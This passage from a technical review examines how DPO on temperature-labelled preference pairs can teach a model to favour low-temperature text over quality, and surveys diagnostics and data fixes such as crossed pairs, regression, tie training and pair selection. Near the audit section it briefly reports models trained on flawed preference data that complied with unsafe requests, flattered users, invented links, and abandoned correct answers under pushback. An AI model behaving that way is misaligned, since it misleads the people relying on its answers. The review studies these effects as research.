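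Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that power sampling also has limits. They compared it with ordinary sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base at T = 0.6, which is already a fairly low temperature.

| Test | Greedy | Sampling at T = 0.6 | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

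On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, power sampling did no better overall than greedy decoding. It also raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Likelihood seems a less useful guide on problems the model rarely solves.

Another of their experiments separates the effect of greater certainty from the effect of choosing better tokens. They let the base model write each solution, but intervened wherever its most likely token differed from the trained model's, which happened at about 4% of positions. Every response began with "Alright", which by itself raised accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. Making the base model use its own most likely token at the other points of disagreement raised accuracy to 14.7%. Using the trained model's most likely token instead raised it to 18.4%, close to the trained model's own 19.3%. Most of the gain after the opening word therefore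 came from changing which token was most likely, which a change in temperature can't do because it leaves the ranking of tokens the same.

### Training on a model's own samples

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report a gain that persists after a search over decoding temperatures and when models are compared on several attempts per problem. They sampled one solution per programming problem from a model and fine-tuned the model on these solutions without checking whether they worked. The percentages below are for Qwen3-30B-Instruct on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems.

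| Problems | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 |
| Hard | 18.3 → 33.6 | 31.1 → 54.1 |

The original model's one-attempt score ranged only from 41.3% to 43.5% across temperatures, so even at its best temperature it scored 11.8 points below the trained model. This gap was much smaller for two models that reason at length before answering, at 2.2 and 1.1 points.

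The method does more than lower the model's effective temperature. With training data sampled without truncation, results depended mainly on the product of the sampling temperature and the later decoding temperature, and were best when that product was about 1.2. Training on solutions sampled at T = 2.0 raised the one-attempt score to 48.1%, even though about 62% of them contained no usable code, provided that truncation removed unlikely tokens during decoding. In a dataset labelled by temperature, these solutions would have been an obvious choice for the rejected responses.

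Zhang, Bai and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in code. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as a variable name that the program has already defined. At a "fork", several tokens would work, such as the first words of different algorithms. A low temperature reduces errors at locks but removes useful options at forks. Training on truncated samples can remove the unlikely tokens at both kinds of position while leaving several good options at forks.

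The optimum for one-token temperature pairs is the same whether only one option works or several do. Suppose the options at a fork have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. With responses sampled at T = 0.3 and T = 0.9, and β = 0.1, the first option's probability rises to 96%. This happens even if the other two would have worked as well, because the pairs contain no information about which options work.

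### What does a more certain model lose?

Extra certainty does the most harm on questions where the model's most probable answer is wrong. Suppose the three tokens in the usual example are complete answers and only the second, with probability 0.3, is right.

| Model | Probability of the favourite, wrong answer | Chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 99.7% |
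| Optimum at β = 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

If tests can identify a working answer, the reference model is by far the most useful of the three. The sharpened models also make wrong answers look more reliable. Someone who asks the same question ten times and treats agreement as confidence would see about six matching wrong answers from the reference model and nine from the β = 1 optimum.

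Majority voting also removes much of the reason to sharpen the model, because with enough samples it already selects the reference model's most common answer. On questions with one-token answers, a colder model would reach the same result with fewer samples, which saves computation but doesn't make the result more accurate.

Measured losses are less extreme than the example, and they depend on the number of attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that power sampling raised accuracy per attempt on MATH-500, but with eight attempts per problem it solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 408. Karan and Du found a better trade-off with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where power sampling matched the original model's success rate over many attempts. GRPO's advantage faded as the number of attempts grew.

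Accuracy can improve without this much loss of variety. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues took only 4% of tokens from the trained model, the mixture was almost as accurate as that model on a single attempt. Given 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. The mixture has to run both models at every step, so the comparison is at equal numbers of attempts, not equal compute.

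### Learning the temperature itself

A developer who wants to find a suitable temperature can learn it directly from preferences. Latent Preference Optimization, the 2024 method described earlier, trains only a small added module that chooses temperatures, so the underlying model's token probabilities don't change.

Suppose the module starts with equal probabilities for T = 0.3 and T = 0.9, and the colder response wins 70% of comparisons on maths prompts. At β = 1, the optimum chooses T = 0.3 for 70% of those prompts. On story prompts, where the warmer response might win more often, the same module can learn the opposite preference. A designer who labels every colder response as chosen decides in advance that colder is better for all prompts.

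The added module also limits what training can change, because it only chooses the temperature. It can learn to use low temperatures for maths, but it can't teach the token model to use more emojis or headings. A developer can override its choice at any time. The module can still learn from a scorer's mistakes, for example if the scorer gives long responses higher scores and one temperature produces more of them. If the token model's most likely answer is wrong, the module can only choose a higher temperature, which might produce a different answer.

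### When is it worth training for a lower temperature?

Changing the decoding temperature takes effect immediately and needs no extra computation, and a developer can use 0.2 for arithmetic and 1.0 for stories. Training applies the same sharpening for every later user. When responses are one token long, a higher decoding temperature can undo that sharpening. For example, if training has raised every probability to the power 3.2, decoding at T = 3.2 restores the original distribution. For longer responses, no single temperature generally reverses the change.

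Training can still be worthwhile if the people who run the model can't control its temperature, for example because another company's software always calls it at T = 1. Even then, fine-tuning on low-temperature samples would be more predictable than DPO, because the result would stay near the temperature of the samples instead of overshooting it.

A stronger reason to train is to get a kind of sharpening that takes a lot of compute at decoding. Karan and Du's power sampling generates about 7.8 extra responses' worth of tokens for every answer. Sampling 50 responses for each of 10,000 training prompts, following Huang and colleagues, produces 500,000 responses, about as many as the extra generation for 64,000 power-sampled answers. For a model that handles millions of requests, training once could take much less compute, if the trained model is as accurate. Self-distillation for code offers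 a similar reason to train, because it changed locks and forks in ways that no single temperature could match.

Temperature-labelled pairs offer little of either advantage. For single tokens, ideal training on these pairs only reproduces a change in temperature that anyone could have set directly. For longer responses, it can favour openings that sequence-level sharpening would avoid. Someone who controls the decoding settings would therefore probably gain more by trying a few temperatures, and has reason to train on such pairs only if the trained model beats greedy decoding of the original.

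## How can one tell which lesson a model has learned?

During DPO, developers usually watch the loss and the reward accuracy, which is how often the implicit reward favours the chosen response. When the lower-temperature response in each pair is labelled as chosen, both metrics improve whether the model is learning to recognise good answers or low-temperature text. Testing on held-out pairs labelled the same way doesn't show which one it has learned.

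A reward accuracy curve can sometimes rule out an explanation. When the accuracy gap is as small as in Roig's tests, correctness alone identifies the chosen response in only 51% of pairs. A reward accuracy of 95% then shows that the model has learned something besides correctness, but it doesn't show what that is or whether the model has also learned correctness. If the rejected responses come from T = 1.5 and most are unreadable, quality alone could explain the 95%.

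Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* how little one can learn from an ordinary held-out set. They trained two models with DPO on a new version of the hotel test, in which irrelevant details such as lobby size usually correlated with quality. They then measured how often the implicit reward was higher for the better hotel in new pairs.

| Model | Details still track quality | Details unrelated to quality | Relationship reversed |
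|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 97.8% | 73.4% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (one run) | 96.1% | 60.9% | 12.7% |

The first column makes the two models look almost equally good, although Qwen relied much more on the irrelevant details.

A test can show whether a model has learned quality or temperature only if the two explanations predict different results. The five tests below meet this condition, but no one seems to have published results from them for a model trained on temperature-labelled pairs, so the predictions come from the theory in earlier sections.

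### Compare decoding temperatures

A developer can test the original and trained models on the same questions at several temperatures, including greedy decoding. For one-token answers, ideal training on temperature labels raises every probability to a power k, which leaves the most likely token, and therefore the greedy answer, unchanged. The trained model at temperature T performs like the original at T/k, so the best score across all temperatures doesn't change either. A model that has learned quality should give better greedy answers and reach a higher best score.

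Results for individual problems are more informative than the average. Sharpening makes a right answer more likely if it was already the model's most probable answer, but less likely if a wrong answer was much more probable. Learning what makes a response better should help in both cases.

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, made this kind of comparison for GRPO with a reward for correct answers. They sampled 64 answers to each of 500 maths problems at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse on easy problems and slightly better on hard ones as the temperature rose. After training, temperature made little difference, an effect they call temperature distillation. Training did not significantly increase the number of problems solved at least once when each model was sampled at its best temperature. The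 largest gains on test problems, about 35 points, were on those the original model already got right about 60% of the time.

Training on correct answers can therefore look much like lowering the temperature, so a flatter curve doesn't prove that a model has learned only to imitate a lower temperature. Other models trained with reinforcement learning show different patterns. In *Universal Reasoner* (2025), a Llama model trained with GRPO scored 30.6% under greedy decoding but 25.3% at T = 0.6. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning often improve as the temperature rises, while its own model, trained only to lower entropy, gets steadily worse. A trained model's curve is hard to interpret without the original model's curve for comparison.

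In the original DPO experiments, researchers sampled summaries of Reddit posts at temperatures from 0 to 1 from the starting model, the DPO model and a model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The DPO model was much less sensitive to temperature than the PPO model. At T = 0.25, human raters preferred the DPO model's summaries to greedy PPO summaries 58% of the time, compared with 43% for the starting model's summaries. Sharpening alone should change little at such a low temperature, so the DPO model had probably learned more than sharpening.

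In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with PPO and their own method at temperatures of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.25. They did not compare these methods with the starting model. On Reddit summaries, DPO did better as the temperature fell, which they say agrees with the original experiments. PPO did worse as the temperature fell, probably because it was trained at T = 1.0. On dialogue, the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

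Their summary results are weak evidence against extreme sharpening in the DPO model. A nearly greedy model would write almost the same summaries at T = 1.0 as at T = 0.25, so lowering the temperature would help it little. But the win rates compare trained models with one another, so some of DPO's improvement may reflect PPO's decline. Also, the DPO labels in both studies came from human comparisons, not from temperature.

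Accuracy under greedy decoding can be a poor measure of quality. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) found that greedy decoding made a DeepSeek reasoning model repeat itself endlessly, and that the model's accuracy differed by 12 to 18 points from its accuracy at T = 0.6. For a Qwen maths model, the two settings agreed within 1.7 points. Counting unfinished answers separately would expose the repetition.

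Some models' performance also changes too little across decoding settings for a sweep to detect much. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that performance typically varied by less than 10% for models trained to follow instructions, compared with up to 31% for base models. For answers longer than one token, temperature labels can also change the greedy answer by favouring different openings, so a changed greedy answer is evidence that the model learned quality only if the new answer is better.

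### Score pairs from one temperature

One test uses pairs in which both answers were sampled at the same temperature, such as 0.7, and an answer key or a careful judge decides which is better. Temperature then carries no information about the label. If the model has learned to favor quality, the better answer should have the higher implicit reward in well over half of the pairs.

A model that has learned only to distinguish sampling temperatures may also pass this test, because right answers tend to be likelier than wrong ones. The developer should therefore also rank the same pairs by the reference model's log-probability. If this ranking picks the better answer 58% of the time and the implicit reward does no better, the result is no evidence that training added knowledge of quality.

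Small effects take many pairs to detect, with about 10,000 needed to distinguish an accuracy of 51% from chance at the usual 95% confidence. Errors by the judge make these effects harder to detect. If a judge picks the wrong winner at random in 20% of pairs, a true accuracy of 70% is measured as 62%. A judge that favours long answers causes a worse problem, because a model that has learned only length would seem to have learned quality.

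### Score crossed pairs

A crossed pair contains a correct answer sampled at T = 0.9 and a wrong answer sampled at T = 0.3. A model that has learned quality should prefer the correct answer, while one that has learned temperature should usually prefer the wrong answer, so its accuracy should fall below 50%. Similarly, both hotel models' accuracy fell below 50% when Moya and colleagues reversed the irrelevant details.

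Adding aligned pairs, in which the colder answer is the correct one, makes it possible to estimate both effects. Let a be the effect of correctness on the margin and b the effect of coming from the lower temperature. If the two effects simply add up, the average margin in favour of the correct answer is

aligned pairs: a + b

crossed pairs: a − b

Half the sum of the two averages is a, and half their difference is b.

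The temperatures alone don't guarantee that the two explanations predict different preferences. If the correct answer is the one the model is most likely to give, it may be more typical of T = 0.3 than the wrong answer is, even though it was sampled at T = 0.9. A model that has learned temperature would then also prefer the correct answer. To avoid this, a developer can calculate each answer's log density ratio and keep only the crossed pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher ratio.

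Crossed pairs also exist only for problems the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so they can't show how training affected its answers to problems it always solved or always failed.

### Regress the implicit reward

Regression uses all the available pairs and estimates the effect of several features at once. In the equation below, Δ is the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and p is the reference model's probability for an answer:

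Δ(implicit reward) = a · Δ(log p) + b · Δ(length) + c · Δ(correctness) + error

For one-token answers, an ideal learner trained to prefer answers sampled at T = 0.3 over those sampled at T = 0.9 has a = 2.22 for any β, and c = 0. A model that has learned correctness has a positive c, and one that has learned length has a nonzero b.

For longer answers, log p is only part of the temperature signal, so the log density ratio, which captures the whole signal, replaces it in the equation. A developer computes this term by scoring the answer under the reference model at T = 0.3 and T = 0.9 and subtracting the second log-probability from the first. An ideal temperature learner would have a weight of 1 on this term, and a model that has moved only part of the way toward that ideal would have a smaller weight.

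The main weakness is that the features vary together. Longer answers have lower total log-probabilities, and correct answers tend to be more probable. When two features are strongly correlated, a small change in the data can shift weight from one to the other. A feature missing from the equation can also distort the weights. For example, if correct answers have clearer layouts, a preference for layout may look like a preference for correctness.

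The regression should include answers that the trained model wrote, because the length bias that Park and colleagues found showed up only on the models' own answers.

### Measure margins on ties

Two equally good answers should have similar implicit rewards. If they differ only in a spurious feature, any large margin between them must come from that feature. Moya and colleagues turn this idea into a measure called counterfactual energy, the average squared margin over N ties:

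E = (1/N) Σₙ mₙ²

where mₙ is the difference between the two implicit rewards in tie n. Squaring removes the effect of which answer comes first.

The hotel test pairs each description with a copy that differs only in irrelevant details. After ordinary DPO, Llama's energy was 27.4, which corresponds to a typical margin of about 5.2, or a predicted preference of 99.5% for one of two equally good hotels. Training from scratch with 2,000 other ties added to the data reduced the energy to 0.48, which corresponds to a preference of about 67%.

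For temperature, a tie could pair two correct, equally clear answers of similar length, one sampled at T = 0.3 and the other at T = 0.9. If the model has learned quality, the margins should be small and favour each temperature about equally often. If it has learned temperature, they should be large and favour the lower-temperature answer. It helps to report the average signed margin alongside the energy, because the energy also counts random differences between texts. Ties between answers sampled at the same temperature show how large those random differences are.

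Energy and accuracy do not always improve together. When Moya and colleagues trained the biased Llama model further on ties, rather than starting again, its accuracy on hotels with uninformative details rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, but its energy also rose, to 32.8. One possible reason is that all its margins had grown, including those that reflected real differences in quality. Comparing the typical margins on ties and on pairs of unequal quality would help to check this.

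Fair ties are harder to build for temperature than for hotel descriptions. A program can replace the lobby size in a description and leave the rest alone, but it can't remove the effects of temperature from a finished answer. Two correct answers may also differ in how well they explain the solution, and a preference for the better explanation would then count as spurious.

### An invented example

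Suppose a developer trains a small model on maths answers with β = 0.1, always choosing the response sampled at T = 0.3 over the one sampled at T = 0.9. The results in this table are invented.

| Measurement | Original model | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy on held-out temperature pairs | – | 95% |
| Maths accuracy, greedy | 62% | 62% |
| Maths accuracy, T = 0.3 | 61% | 62% |
| Maths accuracy, T = 1 | 55% | 61% |
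| Right answer ranked first, both answers from T = 0.7 | 56% (log-probability) | 55% (implicit reward) |
| Average margin for the right answer, aligned pairs | – | 2.1 |
| Average margin for the right answer, crossed pairs | – | −1.8 |
| Regression weight on the log density ratio | – | 0.13 |
| Regression weight on correctness | – | 0.03 ± 0.06 |
| Average margin for the colder of two right answers | – | 1.9 |
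| Energy, right answers from different temperatures | – | 5.0 |
| Energy, right answers from the same temperature | – | 1.4 |

Training raised accuracy at T = 1 by 6 points, to exactly the original model's accuracy at T = 0.3, but left greedy accuracy unchanged. Reward accuracy is 95%, but on pairs sampled at a single temperature, the implicit reward is no better at finding the right answer than the original model's log-probability.

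The aligned and crossed pairs give an effect of 0.15 for correctness and 1.95 for temperature. In the regression, which also accounts for likelihood, the effect of correctness can't be distinguished from zero. When both answers are correct, the model prefers the one sampled at the lower temperature by 1.9, close to the 1.95 from the other pairs. The model has therefore mostly learned to favor low-temperature responses, and the developer could have gotten nearly all of the benefit by decoding the original model at T = 0.3.

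Suppose greedy accuracy had risen to 66% and everything else had stayed the same. Training would have produced a gain that lowering the temperature can't, but the labels might not be the cause. The model might, for example, have learned to finish its answers in the form that the marking program accepts. To check, the developer could train another copy on the same pairs with randomly shuffled labels. If that copy also reached 66%, the preference for colder answers would not be the cause.

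### Audit the data before training

One can find some problems before training the language model by testing whether a simple classifier can predict the label from surface features alone, such as length, punctuation and the number of headings. The formatting classifier that Curci and colleagues built did this very well for some pairs of models. A high score means that a shortcut exists, but the language model may not use it. A low score rules out only shortcuts based on the features the classifier used.

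For temperature-labelled pairs, the reference model can also be used to rank the two responses by their log density ratio, which identifies the colder one as often as any method that sees only the texts can. If the surface classifier is right 60% of the time and the density ratio 99%, most of the evidence is in the choice of words and would remain after removing headings or equalising lengths.

Researchers can use interpretability methods to look for differences that nobody thought to list. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features. Some features respond to recognisable things, such as refusals or religious texts. The researchers grouped related features, compared their activity on chosen and rejected responses, and had a language model describe the groups.

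They analysed Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on it. In one version of the audit, they started from a trait in the responses and looked for the parts of the dataset that reward it. The resulting predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much these traits changed after DPO. In another version, they started from a type of prompt and looked at what the labels reward there. Those predictions accounted for 58%, partly because many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data.

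The audit found examples that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests, and after training the model was indeed easier to persuade to give harmful answers. The audit also found rarer lessons, such as flattering users who proposed speculative physics theories and including links in answers on sensitive topics. The model invented almost all of the links it produced.

Bhalla and colleagues could not always isolate a trait they had named. When they tried to stop the model from learning one formatting habit, such as bold text, its use of tables and emojis often changed too. They also tried to suppress four behaviours tied to particular prompts, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable.

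This kind of audit can also miss traits spread thinly across the data. The researchers found few clearly sycophantic responses in Dolci outside the physics examples. Yet Blank and colleagues found that DPO on OLMo 3's preference data made a model much more likely to abandon correct answers when a user objected.

The method would need to change for temperature-labelled pairs. The audit scores a trait by measuring how much it differs between chosen and rejected responses within one group of examples, then subtracting the average difference in the rest of the dataset. This keeps a general tendency, such as longer chosen responses, from dominating every result. But a preference for low-temperature text would run through the whole dataset, so the subtraction would remove much of the effect the developer is looking for. The plain difference between chosen and rejected responses would be a better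 starting point.

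## How can pairs be built or trained on so that the confound weakens?

A developer who finds that a model has learned to prefer low-temperature text can change the data or the training. The simplest change to the data is to sample both responses in each pair at the same temperature.

### One temperature and a scorer

When both responses in a pair are sampled at the same temperature, temperature can't determine the label, and a scorer can pick the winner. The developer still has to choose that temperature, and experiments suggest that it can be too low as well as too high.

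Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four settings with Gemma-2-9B in *InCo-DPO*. For each prompt, they sampled five responses. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote roughly the first four tokens of each response, and Gemma wrote the rest. They then scored the responses with a reward model and paired the best with the worst. Because all five responses had a Qwen-written opening, having one didn't distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one.

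| T | Consistency weight | Reward gap within pairs | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.0153 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.0157 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.0162 | 70.6% |

The consistency weight compares the probability that Gemma gives each token with the average probability of tokens it samples itself at T = 1. A model's own text usually scores above 0.9 and text from other sources below 0.6. Wang and colleagues explain the peak at T = 0.7 by saying that responses sampled at low temperatures are too alike for the model to learn much from, while those sampled at high temperatures differ more from what it would normally write.

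The first effect is plausible, but the consistency weight is poor evidence for the second. A lower temperature automatically raises the weight by making likely tokens more common. In the earlier three-token example, sampled text would score about 1.10 at T = 0.5 and 0.95 at T = 0.8, although text sampled at 0.8 is closer to the model's own distribution. The win rates also span only 1.8 points on 805 questions, a gap that chance could produce.

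*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* found that the best temperature was about 0.9 for Gemma2-2b-it, which fits a similar pattern, and about 1.0 for Mistral-7B. Lowering the temperature helps up to that point. The proposed explanation is that it makes rejected responses more plausible, and that a model learns more from distinguishing a good answer from a plausible one than from an obviously bad one.

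A second experiment tested this idea on GSM8K problems. The chosen response was always a correct solution. The rejected one was an unrelated text, a solution to a different problem, a wrong solution sampled at T = 1, or a wrong solution sampled at T = 0.7. The trained model's accuracy rose in that order. Temperature labels instead make the rejected response easier to spot, because it is sampled at a higher temperature.

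The best shared temperature also depends on the loss. With losses that rank several responses at once, a temperature of 0.8 worked best for the same Mistral model in a search between 0.8 and 1.2.

Even when all responses are sampled at the same temperature, a scorer can give higher scores to likely or long text. Pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one magnifies this bias. Suppose a scorer's ratings have a correlation of only 0.3 with length, and both follow a normal distribution. In random pairs, the winner is longer 60% of the time. This rises to 69% when the pair is the best and worst of five responses, and to about 89% with 200 responses. The same calculation applies to token likelihood or any other feature that is weakly and positively correlated with the scorer's ratings.

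### Two temperatures with balanced labels

Developers who want to keep two temperatures for variety should shuffle the order in which the judge sees the responses, or ask for a verdict in both orders. If one temperature still wins more often, they can discard some of its wins until each wins half the pairs.

This has to happen within each type of prompt, because opposite preferences on maths and story prompts can cancel out in the overall average, as in the earlier example with headings.

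Balancing removes mean bias because the chosen and rejected responses then come from each temperature equally often. It doesn't remove leakage, which arises when a spurious feature varies together with the intended one. In the earlier two-feature example, the weights were −0.04 on correctness and 0.81 on token likelihood. If balancing brings the mean difference in likelihood to zero and changes nothing else, the weights become 0.22 on correctness and −0.07 on likelihood. The model now learns mostly correctness, but a small weight on likelihood remains because likely answers still tend to be correct.

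Whether balancing helps depends on why one temperature was winning. Suppose position bias gives the colder response 75% of the wins between equally good answers, as in the example based on NVIDIA's recipe. Balancing brings its share back to 50%, so the labels no longer favour either temperature.

Suppose instead that a fair judge, reading the responses in shuffled order, prefers the colder one in 70% of maths pairs because it has fewer mistakes. The developer balances 1,000 such pairs by keeping 300 of the 700 that the colder response won and all 300 that it lost. Wherever the texts reveal their temperatures, this lowers the log-odds of a colder win by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A colder response that had a 70% chance of winning now has a 50% chance. When the two answers are equally good, the colder one's chance falls from 50% to 30%, so balancing has created a preference for hotter text.

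Shuffling should therefore come first. If the imbalance disappears, position caused it and no balancing is needed. If it remains, the developer has to decide whether the judge is rewarding something worth having. Earlier experiments on balancing length had mixed results, which is another reason to be cautious about balancing.

Balancing can't help pairs labelled by temperature. Temperature alone decided those labels, so reversing half of them would remove the preference for text sampled at low temperature but leave the labels random.

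### Choosing among candidate pairs

A developer who has several responses per prompt can also choose pairs that differ in quality and in little else. Huang and Goyal propose a measure for this in *DCRM*, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

DCRM = (σ(Δr) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here Δr is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The edit distance e is the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The numerator represents the differences a designer wants, and the denominator represents all differences.

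For example, a pair with a reward margin of 0.04, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 100 scores about 0.000020. A pair with a reward margin of 0.03, an edit distance of 200 and a log-probability difference of 50 scores about 0.000030. The second pair ranks higher even though its reward margin is smaller.

The term p makes the measure relevant to temperature because low-temperature text differs from high-temperature text mainly in how likely its tokens are. Selecting pairs with a small p shrinks that difference but doesn't control which response is preferred, so the likelier response may still win most of the remaining pairs.

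Huang and Goyal first checked whether the measure predicts training results. Across their datasets, it correlated with the gain on AlpacaEval at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. They then used it in a method called best-of-N² pairing, which takes the pair that scores highest on the measure from N responses to a prompt. The usual method takes the pair with the largest reward margin. The table shows win rates in per cent, first with the original pairs and then with the reselected ones.

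| Trained model | Source of responses | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Itself | 22.4 → 22.4 | 16.7 → 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | 15.5 → 17.4 | 10.4 → 11.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 14.1 → 16.8 | 10.6 → 11.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Itself | 22.8 → 24.8 | 18.9 → 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B | 19.4 → 21.7 | 16.0 → 16.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 20.0 → 24.5 | 13.6 → 19.2 |

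The gains are largest when the responses come from two different models, but that comparison is not quite fair because the original pairs used one response from each model, while the new method could select from several. As a result, the average reward margin also rose by more than half.

The rows in which a model learned from its own responses are closer to the case of pairs sampled at different temperatures. For Llama-3.2-1B, reselection cut the average log-probability difference from 120 to 64 but the reward margin by only 15%, and scores rose by 1 to 2 points. For Llama-2-7B, it had almost no effect. Huang and Goyal suspect that this model's responses were already too similar for reselection to help much.

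For Llama-2-7B, leaving out the reward margin lowered the AlpacaEval score from 22.4% to 14.8%, because the method then picked pairs that barely differed in anything, including quality. Leaving out p lowered it only to 22.1%, but p already had little influence on which pairs were chosen, since it averaged about 30 in those pairs and the edit distance averaged about 400. The small drop therefore doesn't show that differences in likelihood are harmless. A developer worried about temperature could give p more weight, but would have to test whether that helps.

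### How extreme should the pair be?

The usual way to build a judged pair is to take the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that this can work less well as the number of samples grows. They sampled up to 200 responses per prompt at T = 0.8 from each of four models. In most cases, the trained model's win rate fluctuated or fell as the pool grew from 5 to 200 responses.

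To find out which responses make the best pairs, one study treated the rewards for each prompt as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It picked seven responses per prompt: the lowest, the highest and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These make 21 possible pairs, and the study trained each of four models on every kind of pair.

The best rejected response was usually the one at μ − 2σ rather than the lowest-scoring one. The best chosen response was either the highest-scoring one or the one at μ + 2σ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than pairing the highest with the lowest. Pairs whose scores were too close did much worse, with a win rate of 34.6% when μ + 2σ was chosen over μ + σ.

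Pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses also had the lowest training loss but didn't give the best model. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. Shortcuts would produce the same pattern, since a scorer's mild bias has the strongest effect at the most extreme scores. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the chosen response is longer in 89% of pairs at the extremes of 200 samples, compared with 81% at μ ± 2σ. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

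A simpler rule based on this result rejects the worst of five random responses and chooses the best of all n. The worst of five is meant to stand in for μ − 2σ, although in a normal distribution it averages only about 1.2σ below the mean. With 400 responses per prompt, the rule gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the usual pairing at the same sample size. But an earlier published result for the usual pairing with five samples was 48.2%, so the extra 395 samples added less than a percentage point.

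The rule does not correct for the scorer's biases. As n grows, the chosen response moves further into the high-scoring part of the distribution, where scores reflect both quality and those biases.

### Limiting the difference in length

Filtering pairs can directly reduce one known confound. For the LLM-jp-4 models, Liu and colleagues limited the length ratio between paired answers to 1.5 to 1. They report no comparison with unfiltered data, so the effect of the filter is unknown.

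The limit caps how much the two answers in a pair can differ in length, but not which one is longer. If every chosen answer had 300 tokens and every rejected one 200, all the pairs would pass and length would still predict every label.

The filter targeted the length of the final answer, but the DPO loss summed log-probabilities over the whole response, including the reasoning these models write before the answer, without dividing by length. The judge was also instructed not to penalise differences in reasoning length. A large difference in reasoning length could therefore pass the filter and still affect the margin. One of the length-corrected losses described earlier would address the summing, but not any link between length and the label.

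### Training on ties

Tie training deliberately adds unwanted differences to the data, in pairs where they can't predict the label, whereas the remedies so far try to keep them out. A tie consists of two equally good responses that differ in spurious features. The developer either includes each tie twice, with a different response labeled as chosen each time, or picks the chosen response at random. The DPO loss stays the same.

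If m is the gap between the implicit rewards of the two responses, the loss for both orders together is

−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)

This loss is lowest at m = 0, where it equals 1.39. At m = 2 it is 2.25. A preference for either response raises it.

In the log-linear model used by Moya and colleagues, ties add nothing to the average difference μ, because the two orders cancel. They do add to the average squared difference in the spurious features, which makes weight on those features more costly. If a share α of the training pairs are ordinary and the rest are ties, the weights settle where

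[α Σ + (1 − α) Σ_tie] θ = (2α/β) μ

Here Σ_tie holds the average products of differences within ties. Applied to the earlier example, the equation gives these weights, in the same units as before:

| Training data | Weight on correctness | Weight on token likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| No ties | −0.04 | 0.81 |
| 30% ties, likelihood differs as much as in ordinary pairs | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 30% ties, average squared difference five times as large | 0.13 | 0.24 |
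| 50% ties, average squared difference five times as large | 0.16 | 0.13 |

As the weight on likelihood shrinks, the weight on correctness rises because correctness has to explain more of the labels. Ties with larger differences in likelihood are far more effective than ordinary ties.

Moya and colleagues prove that, for any number of features, mixed training doesn't increase the overall size of the spurious weights, measured on a scale that accounts for how much each feature varies. That size shrinks whenever the ties differ in features that the model would otherwise rely on. With a single spurious feature, mixed training also doesn't increase the harm from a change in that feature after deployment, to a first approximation. Like the rest of their theory, the result assumes small margins.

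### What ties did for the hotel test

For the hotel test, Moya and colleagues made each tie from two hotels of nearly equal quality. They gave one, picked at random, the most impressive irrelevant details, such as the newest building and the largest lobby, and the other the least impressive. They also assigned the label at random. As a control, they made other ties in which the irrelevant details still followed the small remaining difference in quality. Ties made up 30% of the training data. The table shows how often Llama-3.2-1B picked the better hotel.

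| Test pairs | No ties | Ties with strong, random contrast | Control ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details track quality, as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Details unrelated to quality | 74.0% | 82.9% | 81.9% |
| Relationship reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% | 76.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't fall. In the reversed test, more than half of the gain came from adding the control ties, which are nearly equal pairs with random labels. The strong contrast added another 10 points.

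A model that still relied a little on the irrelevant details should do worse when they are reversed than when they are uninformative, but this model did better. Either the ties overcorrected slightly or the two test sets differ in difficulty.

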